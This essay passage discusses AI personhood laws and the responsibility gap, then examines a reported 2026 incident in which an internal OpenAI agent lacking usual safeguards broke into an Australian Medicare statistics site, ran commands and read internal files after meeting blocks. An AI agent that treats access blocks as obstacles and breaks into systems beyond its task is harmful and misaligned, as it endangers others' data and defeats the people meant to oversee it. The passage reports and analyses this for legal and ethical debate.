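Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's law of 2024 prevents government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. It also covers bodies of water, so Utah couldn't make a river a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui in 2017. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient", refuse them personhood, and make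 their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause.

These laws prevent a company from avoiding responsibility by calling its software a person. But a law that declares AI systems nonsentient doesn't make them unable to feel, just as a law that let courts fine dogs wouldn't make dogs blameworthy.

California dealt with blame-shifting more directly. Since January 2026, its law has barred people and companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which is a better excuse and the one on which Matthias's argument relies.

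### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already failed to get private data from another Australian agency. On the Medicare site, it made the server run its commands, read parts of some internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

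Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Before we could blame the agent as we blame a burglar, we would need to know whether it treated the blocks as a reason to stop or only as an obstacle. A burglar understands from a locked door that the owner wants him to stay out, whereas a mouse just looks for another hole. We can't tell from the public accounts how the agent treated the blocks.

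In practice, the government complained to the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". Lack of intent is a common excuse, and it may be partly fair here. The break-in happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI perhaps had less reason in June to expect such a thing. But its staff had chosen to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet, and people can be at fault for earlier decisions of that kind.

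OpenAI has a much weaker excuse for its delay in telling anyone. Its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but didn't write to the Australian government until 10 September, and then sent the message to an address for tips from the public. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed. There is no responsibility gap here, because people knew what had happened and could have reported it sooner. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later told parliament that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

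The government had its own failures to explain. Its systems hadn't detected the break-in, its staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident for nine days.

In September, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. No charges had been laid by late November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

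The government instead accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, including a duty to report incidents and a regulator that can impose penalties. The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if an AI model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

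An offence of this kind would let a court convict a company without deciding whether its agent was sapient, because the crime would be the company's own carelessness. But it would leave part of the responsibility gap open. If a company took every reasonable step and its agent still broke in, the company wouldn't be guilty, and there might be nobody else to blame.
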